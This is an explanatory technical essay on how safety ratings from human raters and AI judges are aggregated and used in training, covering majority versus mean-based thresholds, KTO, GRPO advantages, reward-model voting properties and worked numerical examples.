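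When every rater has equal weight, whoever recruits the raters decides how much weight each group gets. At the rates in Homan and colleagues' example, a pool of only Black and White raters would have a majority for "unsafe" if more than about 41% of the pool were Black. If 15% were Black, 41% of all the raters would call the conversation unsafe, and majority rule would not reject it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) makes a similar point about older people, who are rare among online annotators and may see posts about ageing differently.

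Most projects have already given some raters a weight of zero by removing them. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who rated the smaller DICES set, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, but removed them only after inspecting their answers by hand. Without this inspection, a filter for frequent disagreement would remove careless raters but could also remove the only people in the pool with a particular view.

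### What happens to a minority's objection

Suppose 104 raters judge a response, and all 23 members of one group object to it. The table shows how the verdict depends on the other 81 raters and on the rest of the batch. Yes marks make up 60% of all marks in the lenient batch, roughly as in the smaller DICES set, and 40% in the strict batch.

| Objections from the other 81 | Yes marks | Majority rule (more than 52) | Mean rule, lenient batch (more than 62.4) | Mean rule, strict batch (more than 41.6) |
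|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 | 61 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 32 | 49 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

In the first row, everyone in the group rejects the response, but both rules accept it. In the second row, the mean rule rejects the response, as the group did, but only because the raters approved so much else. The last row is the most troubling for a safety check. Most raters reject the response, including everyone in the group, yet the mean rule accepts it because the rest of the batch is rated worse.

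The mean rule gives every objection more weight in a lenient batch and less in a strict one. It counts 23 objections from a single group exactly as much as 23 scattered through the pool, so it does not protect minorities as such. A developer who wants a group's shared objection to matter must record who belongs to the group and use that information.

With the higher bar of a lenient batch, the DICES crowd would be somewhat more cautious, rejecting conversations that more than half but fewer than about 60% of raters called safe. This would bring the crowd closer to the experts only if many of the disputed conversations fall in that range. The project sampled deliberately provocative conversations, and a different mix would have changed the bar.

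### What dataset builders do with the ratings

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes majority voting as standard practice for combining annotations. It trained models to imitate the safety judgements of different demographic groups and found that most groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. For hate speech, Fleisig and colleagues describe the average rating as the usual training target. Rastogi and colleagues report that image safety evaluations often average three to five scores and compare the result with a fixed threshold.

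Some teams document why they chose their threshold. *LionGuard* (2024), a project to build a content filter for local use, had three language models label its training texts. The developers considered calling a text unsafe when two models said so, but required all three because this gave more accurate labels. A text was therefore accepted if even one model labeled it safe. That rule makes sense if wrongly accepting a text is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, but it is an odd default for a safety filter if accepting unsafe text does more harm.

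The following projects handled their ratings in quite different ways.

| Source | Ratings per item | Items per rater | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues, smaller set | 104 after filtering | 350 (all) | Publish all ratings, with a separate expert label |
| Rastogi and colleagues | About 32 | About 50 | Publish all ratings, and use the most common score for some comparisons |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 6 | About 50 | Train on scores from the targeted group, with a fixed cut at 3 out of 5 |
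| Fleisig and colleagues | 5 | About 20 | Predict each rater's score separately |
| *LionGuard* | 3 (language models) | All | Unsafe only if all three agree |

None of these papers sets its cutoff at the batch average. Several keep the individual ratings, which lets later users choose their own rule for accepting or rejecting. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) provides three versions of its labels. One requires a 70% majority and otherwise records a disagreement, another gives the full distribution of answers, and the third comes from a model that estimates which annotators are trustworthy. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predicted disagreement to send contested posts to human moderators. Keeping the distribution preserves minority views in the data, but a filter that must block or allow a post still needs a cutoff.

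A single rating may also combine several earlier answers. Each rater in the smaller DICES set answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and the researchers counted that rater's overall verdict as unsafe if any answer was yes. If none was yes but at least one was "unsure", the verdict was unsure. This is a veto rule within each rater, followed by a majority vote across raters. About 6% of the verdicts were unsure, which a binary ballot can't record. An analyst has to either drop them, which leaves partial ballots, or count them as a yes or a no.

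With the small panels that most projects use, the choice between majority rule and the mean rule often affects few items or none. Suppose just over 60% of all marks are yes, as in the smaller DICES set. With three raters per item, the average is about 1.8 approvals, so both rules accept items with two or three. With five raters, the average is just above 3, so the rules differ only on items with exactly three approvals. The size of the panel can matter more than the rule, because no rule can take account of an objection from someone who never saw the item. If a group makes up 10% of the raters, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time, and a panel of three 73% of the time.

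## What training does with an above-average or below-average label

The harm from a wrong verdict on a model's response depends on how the developer uses the verdict in training. The developer can fine-tune the model on accepted responses alone, or also train it to avoid rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, each response's score instead determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

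### Keeping only the accepted responses

To filter, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, discards the rejected ones and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the rest. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. In the online version, the responses come from the current model, not from a copy saved before training. All accepted responses have the same weight in the update.

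Suppose 100 raters judge three responses to each of two prompts. They approve the responses to the first prompt at rates of 70%, 70% and 60%, and the responses to the second at 7%, 7% and 6%. Majority rule keeps all three responses to the first prompt and none to the second, while the mean rule keeps the two with the highest approval for each prompt. Under the mean rule, the model learns to imitate two responses that 93% of the raters rejected and learns nothing from one that 60% approved.

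In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, online filtering did better than offline filtering on two benchmarks, and reinforcement learning did better than both. *DeepSeekMath* credits reinforcement learning's ability to penalise bad responses and to reward good ones by different amounts. However, the methods also differed in the source of the reward, because the filter checked whether the final answer was correct, while reinforcement learning used a reward model's scores.

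### Learning from desirable and undesirable examples

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from both kinds of label. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response y and a label, desirable or undesirable. KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref:

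r = ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

This number is positive if the response is now more likely than it was under the reference model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a desirable response
- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) for an undesirable one.

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of the two labels. The reference point z₀ is, in theory, the average of r over the model's own responses to the prompt. Sampling those responses is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small set of training examples with another prompt's response and averages r over these pairs. It replaces a negative average with zero.

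In KTO, the label alone determines whether training pushes a response up or down, so z₀ does not serve as the mean rule's bar, even though it is an average. This reference point affects only the size of the push, which is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as r moves away from it. Some mislabelled examples can therefore have little effect on training, but so may correct ones that are hard to learn. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning benchmark BBH.

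For developers who have numerical ratings, the paper suggests treating scores above "some threshold" as desirable, but it doesn't specify the threshold. The mean rule would supply both labels for every prompt whose responses differ in approval, but KTO does not need both. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. A judge model rated its answers better than reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% after direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses. The margins of error are about four points, so this is not a clear win for KTO, but it shows that KTO works without both labels for each prompt.

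A developer can also skip aggregation and treat every rater's mark as a separate KTO example. The loss then implies a threshold of its own. If a share s of raters approve a response, the upward push is proportional to s × λ_D and the downward push to (1 − s) × λ_U, so the direct effect is to raise the response's probability when

s > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U).

With equal weights, this is majority rule. But when one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that λ_D × n_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U × n_U, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. When the two products are equal, the threshold is n_D/(n_D + n_U), the share of yes marks in the whole dataset. If every response has the same number of raters, this is the mean rule applied to the whole dataset as one batch.

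For example, if 75% of the marks are yes, a ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 75% approval and a ratio of 1.5 puts it at 67%. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the paper suggests a ratio below 1, which raises the threshold above the average. So a developer who adjusts the weights only to correct an imbalance in the data also chooses an acceptance rule. KTO is still in use, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, builds on it to train models that write code.

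### Group-relative advantages and the mean rule

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. Its *group-relative advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it penalises drifting too far from a reference model.

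Suppose n raters judge every response in the group, and a response's reward is the share who approve it. If yᵢ is its approval count and ȳ the group's average count, then

rᵢ − mean = (yᵢ − ȳ)/n.

Dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change the sign, so if the mean rule treats the group as its batch, the advantage is positive exactly when the rule accepts the response, negative exactly when it rejects it, and zero when the response ties. If all the shares are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the usual convention sets every advantage to zero, which matches the mean rule because every response ties.

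No published paper appears to state this identity. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) comes closest, rewriting the numerator as the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over all responses j in the group. If the rewards are approval shares, each difference is a majority margin divided by n, so the average is the symmetric Borda score divided by G × n. However, the paper combines preferences from a reward and a reference model, not from several raters.

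The table applies the formula to the two prompts from the filtering example.

| Share approving | Share minus group mean | Advantage | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.033 | +0.71 | Accept |
| 0.70 | +0.033 | +0.71 | Accept |
| 0.60 | −0.067 | −1.41 | Accept |
| 0.07 | +0.003 | +0.71 | Reject |
| 0.07 | +0.003 | +0.71 | Reject |
| 0.06 | −0.007 | −1.41 | Reject |

Both groups get the same advantages. Training lowers the probability of a response that 60% of raters approve and raises the probability of two that 93% reject. With two responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, so a one-vote lead has the same effect as every rater approving one response and rejecting the other.

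Supporters of GRPO regard the comparison within a group as a strength. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that it cancels out the prompt's difficulty, because every response in the group answers the same question. The mean rule corrects for lenient raters in a similar way. *DeepSeekMath* adds that relative scores suit reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

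### Why a poor verdict can be a sound update

An advantage determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability, which need not match a judgement of whether the response is acceptable. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half, and 70% of raters approve A while 60% approve B. The average approval is 65%, and the only way to raise it is to give A more often and B less often. Training should therefore lower B's probability even though most raters approve it. If the approval rates were 7% and 6%, training should still raise A's probability even though few raters approve it.

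The standard defence of subtracting an average is that it makes updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. In the simplest form of this training, each sampled response contributes its reward times ∇ ln π(y), the change to the model's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of y. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the expected update by −b times

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

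because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The example with answers A and B shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and writes A with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A changes θ in proportion to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and sampling B changes it in proportion to 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30, for an average of +0.025. With a baseline of 0.65, either sample gives +0.025. The expected update is the same, but the individual update no longer depends on which answer the model sampled.

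This defence requires, among other things, that the baseline not depend on the response it is subtracted from. GRPO does not meet this condition, because the group mean includes that response's own reward. The violation is harmless, however. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the result is the same as comparing each response with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. For the response with 60% approval, the others average 0.7, so the difference is −0.1, and two thirds of that is the −0.067 in the table.

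The responses must also come from the current model, because the sum weights each response by its current probability, π(y). Many GRPO implementations make several updates from the same responses. They correct for the change in probabilities but limit the correction, so the match is only approximate.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the expected objective because it changes how much each prompt counts. With pass-or-fail rewards and a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of passing, so the update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch leaves the best policy unchanged, but dividing by a separate one for each group breaks the paper's guarantee that training converges. Vojnovic and Yun find that without the division, the reward part of GRPO's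 objective matches that of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Finally, raising average approval has to be worthwhile. If responses with 7% and 6% approval are both unsafe, preferring one to the other achieves little. A developer who wants responses to pass a fixed standard could give a reward of 1 to those that most raters approve and 0 to the rest. Every response in the two groups would then get an advantage of zero.

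Some researchers doubt that baselines matter mainly because they reduce noise. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which the variance of certain updates can be unbounded with or without a baseline. On this view, a baseline mainly controls how aggressively training changes the model. A suitable baseline still provably preserves the expected update, but real training takes finite steps from small groups, so two baselines with the same expected update can lead to different models.

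### Why this defence does not cover filtering

Reinforcement learning subtracts the average from the reward but still uses the reward's size. Filtering uses the average as a threshold to decide which responses the model will imitate, so changing the threshold changes the training objective.

Suppose a model gives three answers equally often, with approval shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Reinforcement learning on the shares favours the answer with 0.9, whatever fixed baseline the developer subtracts. The mean rule's bar is 0.5, so a filter keeps the first two answers. A model that learns to reproduce the filtered set gives each of them half the time, for an average approval of 0.75. A bar of 0.65 would keep only the best answer and raise the average to 0.9.

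Filtering also loses differences in the strength of the push between prompts. Without division by the standard deviation, the push towards a response with 7% approval in the earlier example is only a tenth as strong as the push towards one with 70%, but a filter gives both the same weight. KTO has a similar problem if a developer first turns the shares into labels, though Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores. A simple safeguard for filtering is to keep only responses that are above the group average and pass a fixed threshold.

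### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, all eight rewards match less than 1% of the time when the model has a 50% chance of passing, 43% of the time when the chance is 10%, and 66% when it is 95%. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, easy prompts produced an update on an average of 5.26 steps per run, learnable prompts on 3.13, and the hardest prompts on 2.14.

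*DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, a method it calls dynamic sampling. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with all of the paper's changes. Dynamic sampling, the last change added, raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. The experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would have added without the other changes.

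The extra sampling also takes compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that reported training steps usually count only updates, though there can be about five times as many sampling steps. It calculates that getting at least one pass and one fail for the same prompt takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses, which is 3 when p is 50% and about 100 when p is 1%. The paper proposes a method that needs only one response per prompt.

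Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it limited further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. However, the version in *DAPO* keeps or discards whole groups, so it would not do this.

Two other papers find that discarding groups distorts the average advantages of the responses that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) concludes that dynamic sampling teaches the model more to avoid wrong answers it has seen than to repeat rare correct ones.

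If each response has a 10% chance of passing and groups contain eight responses, discarding uniform groups raises the average penalty for a wrong response from about 0.09 to 0.17, before any division by the standard deviation. The average advantage of a correct response stays at about 0.79. The average penalty nearly doubles because discarding removes about half of the wrong responses, all with advantages of zero. Refilling the batch with randomly chosen prompts therefore makes the expected update larger without changing its direction, so the distortion affects the meaning of individual advantages more than the direction of training.

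*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a related objection, that discarding uniform groups concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. Keeping those groups would not help, because plain GRPO learns nothing from them. The paper's remedy is to sample more responses to hard prompts, which can produce the rare success needed for training.

When rewards are approval shares from many raters, exact ties are less common, but tiny differences can have large effects. Suppose all 100 raters approve seven of eight responses and 99 approve the eighth. The eighth response's standardised advantage is −2.65, the same as if all 100 had rejected it.

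### Removing the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They argue that dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the three methods as different treatments of that standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

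GRPO gives hard prompts more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than moderately difficult ones. For pass-or-fail rewards in a large group, where p is the chance of success, the average size of an advantage is 2p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and 2√(p(1 − p)) under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. A prompt with a 10% chance of success therefore gets 36% as much weight as one with an even chance under Dr. GRPO, and 60% as much under GRPO.

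Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, but they also removed a division by response length, so this result does not isolate the standard deviation. Several later experiments do:

- In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised the scores of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by an average of 0.06.
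- In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, models trained with the division generally performed worse at the end of training.
- *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalising within groups, normalising within larger minibatches and not normalising at all.

The case for removing the division is stronger when rewards are graded, as approval shares are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, with the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get about the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its tests on open-ended tasks, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. The model was trained on that same reward, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean it wrote better responses.

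Another option is to subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that this worked better than dividing by the group's standard deviation on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. But *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) got its best results from subtracting the group mean without either form of normalisation. It found that batch normalisation made advantages depend mainly on each query's difficulty.

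Most of these results favour not dividing by the group's standard deviation, though the benefit varies with the model and the task. None of the experiments used shares of human approval as rewards. In the example above with two groups of three responses, removing the division would make the advantages in the low-approval group ten times smaller than those in the high-approval group. Their signs would stay the same, because they depend only on whether a response scores above or below its group's mean.

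### Putting a floor under the group average

Garg and colleagues' method, CoRPO, sets the baseline to the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0.5 for approval shares, the advantages before standardisation stay the same in the high-approval group but all become negative in the low-approval group (−0.43, −0.43 and −0.44). A response then gets a positive advantage only if both majority rule and the mean rule accept it. Training therefore no longer raises the probability of responses that nearly everyone rejects, but it still lowers the probability of the response with 60% approval.

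The researchers tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B to rate two candidate solutions to a problem. The reward was 0.5 or 1 if the model rated the correct solution higher, depending on the gap between its ratings, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one group, the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125 under GRPO. With a threshold of 0, its advantage under CoRPO was −1. Wrong judgements with positive advantages made up 18% of one batch from early in GRPO training.

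The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better to new kinds of problem. The evidence is thin, since accuracy on the new kind of problem rose by 1.5 points in one case and 0.2 in the other, while accuracy on the kind used in training fell by about 1.5 points in both. The argument about baselines implies we should expect small differences. A fixed threshold and the group mean can give a response opposite signs and still produce the same expected update, so CoRPO can differ from GRPO only through noise, limits on the size of updates, and the slight bias from choosing the higher of two baselines.

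## Combining reward models and AI judges

Even a single reward model combines the judgements of many people. Raters usually see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit the *Bradley–Terry model* to their choices. This model gives each response x a score r(x) and assumes that raters prefer x to z with probability σ(r(x) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If x scores one point higher than z, this probability is about 73%. Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

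### One reward model orders responses by Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as chance, but raters also differ in income, values and how they read their instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these differences hidden context when they are missing from the reward model's input. They prove that training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response beats a response from the batch.

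The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The theorem also assumes that a best set of scores exists, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) restate the result for comparisons in which some responses appear more often than others, so frequent opponents count for more in the average. They trace its equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on paired comparisons in the 1920s.

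That equation also gives the proof. At the best scores, a small change to any one score cannot improve the fit. If there is no penalty on large scores, this means that for every response x

average over z of σ(r(x) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer x to z.

The left side is the win rate the scores predict for x, and the right side is x's actual win rate. All responses face the same opponents, so the predicted win rate rises with the score. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

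Win rates average one half over a batch, because every win for one response is a loss for another. The symmetric Borda score is positive exactly when a response's win rate is above one half. The Borda mean rule therefore accepts the responses that win more than half of their comparisons on average.

With three responses, accepting those whose learned scores are above average always gives the same result as the Borda-style mean rule. With four, the two rules can disagree even when the scores fit the win rates exactly, as in this example.

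| Response | Learned score | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 99.7% |
| B | 0 | 58.9% |
| C | −2 | 20.7% |
| D | −2 | 20.7% |

A cut at the average score, 0.25, accepts only A, while the Borda mean rule accepts A and B. The two differ because A's high score raises the average a lot, but its win rate can't go above 100%. The theorem guarantees only the order of the scores, and the average depends on the distances between them.

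The batches also differ between training and use. The win rates in training come from comparisons with the responses in the dataset, but when the developer uses the reward model, the average comes from a new group of responses, which may be much better or worse.

There is still a good reason to compare scores only within a prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities for that prompt unchanged, so comparisons within prompts can't show whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another. The added points don't affect which responses score above the prompt's average, but they can affect which ones pass a fixed threshold for all prompts. A developer who wants to know whether every response to a prompt is unacceptable, however, needs another kind of rating.

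Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Reward learning then follows Copeland's rule, which ignores the size of each majority. Using the average reward score as the cutoff for acceptance would then resemble the Copeland mean rule more than the Borda mean rule.

### What comparisons say about strength of preference

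A comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response was. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count, in effect, replaces each rater's valuation of a response with the share of the batch that the rater likes less, counting ties as half, and then averages these shares over the raters.

In one of their examples, 60% of raters value response a at 10 and the rest at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities also prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model scores b highest. A cutoff at the mean of the three averages, 3.6, accepts only a, while the Borda mean rule accepts both a and b.

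Whether this is a fault depends on what the strong preferences are about. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but the few who need the information need it badly, and Borda count gives their need too little weight. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

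No method can recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters value b 3 points more than a, and the other half value it 1 point less. Now suppose instead that the first half value b 1 point more than a, and the other half value it 3 points less. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but b is better on average in the first and a is better in the second.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

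If every rater prefers one response to another, a reward model should give the first a higher score. Economists call this requirement *Pareto optimality*. Borda count satisfies it, but the Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can violate Pareto optimality when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

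The following example is a small version of theirs. Four responses have two features each:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.001 | 0.0015 |

Sixty percent of the raters judge by the sum of the features and rank the responses a, b, d, c. The others want as little of the first feature as possible and rank them d, c, b, a. Everyone prefers d to c. If the data contain every rater's choice on every pair, the best weights are about 0.20 for the first feature and 0.10 for the second. Response d then scores about −0.00005, just below c's score of 0.

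The weights mostly reflect the disputed comparisons between distant responses, such as a and c. Responses c and d are so similar that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss. The example also violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the scores to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, if some choice of weights can produce it. In this example, the majority ranking is a, b, d, c.

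More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. The proof fixes the size of the reward model first and then builds a dataset on which it fails, using eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It therefore doesn't show that a large reward model will fail on a given dataset. In the examples that Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy construct, the two responses in the reversed pair are nearly identical, so the mistake may do little harm. The theorems matter more because they show that a property of a voting rule can be lost when a model approximates the rule.

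Researchers have proposed repairs at different stages of training. Ge and colleagues change the rule to *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some choice of feature weights could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This method satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that each rater's ranking follows from some weighting of the features.

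Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the comparison data. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. Majority consistency can still fail. Developers choose which pairs to show raters, so they could move closer to this design, though real responses will never be spread so evenly.

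*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds a separate correction to each response's score. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight can put the middle one first, but a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for that response can. The method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. But a new response has no correction, so the researchers also developed a version that reduces violations using only the weighted sum. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this version produced 16.12% fewer violations than ordinary training with the same kind of reward. They also point out an easily corrected wrong parameter value in the original proof by Ge and colleagues.

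### Near-copies among the responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and these versions can change the scores of other responses. Suppose response x wins 20% of its comparisons with a strong response and 90% with a weak one. Its average win rate is 55%, so the Borda mean rule accepts it. Adding a paraphrase of the strong response to the dataset lowers x's average to 43%, and the rule rejects it.

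*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes an axiom to prevent this, *robustness to approximate clones*. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must receive almost the same score, and adding it must barely change the scores of existing responses. Standard reward learning violates the axiom. The paper's fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. A response and its paraphrase then share roughly the weight that the response had alone. In the example, this returns x's average win rate to 55%.

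The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-copies to the dataset changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, the scores hardly changed. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they don't claim to know how common it is in real datasets.

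The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. A measure based on wording might treat "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" as near-copies, although one answer is dangerous. The axiom is also better suited to learning what people value than to dividing a given list, where each copy counts as much as any other member.

### How far the result can be from what raters want

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average value a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. They assume that each rater values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those values. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of raters.

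A parameter β determines how reliably raters choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. In the worst case, then, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average value.

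For large β, this lower bound is about β/2, while Borda count's distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β². The gap widens when training must keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually must, because the distortion of standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with β. That distortion has no limit if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

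Gölz and colleagues favour an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which keeps distortion at about β/2 in both settings. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture, and does not use scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda scores, counted as wins, are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so standard training favours red. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so Nash learning always chooses blue.

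This objection applies to picking a winner by Borda count, not to the Borda mean rule, which accepts both red and blue because the average score is 5. The distortion bounds likewise concern a method that chooses responses, not the quality of a split. They do apply when a developer trains a model to produce the highest-scoring response.

### Adding scores or counting approvals

A developer with several reward models or AI judges has to choose between averaging their scores and first turning each model's scores into yes or no. Suppose three models score four responses:

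| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The average scores of the responses are 10.67, 2.67, 0.67 and 2, and their mean is 4. A cutoff at the mean accepts only response 1, which models A and B score below their own averages. If each model instead approves the responses it scores above its own average, A and B each approve responses 2 and 4, and C approves response 1. The approval counts are then 1, 2, 0 and 2, with an average of 1.25, so the mean rule accepts responses 2 and 4 but not response 1.

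Other methods fall between these two. One subtracts each model's mean from its scores, divides by the model's standard deviation, and averages the results across models. Another applies the Borda mean rule using only each model's ranking of the responses.

| Method | Combined scores of responses 1 to 4 | Bar | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw scores | 10.67, 2.67, 0.67, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average standardised scores | 0.15, 0.63, −1.00, 0.21 | 0 | 1, 2 and 4 |
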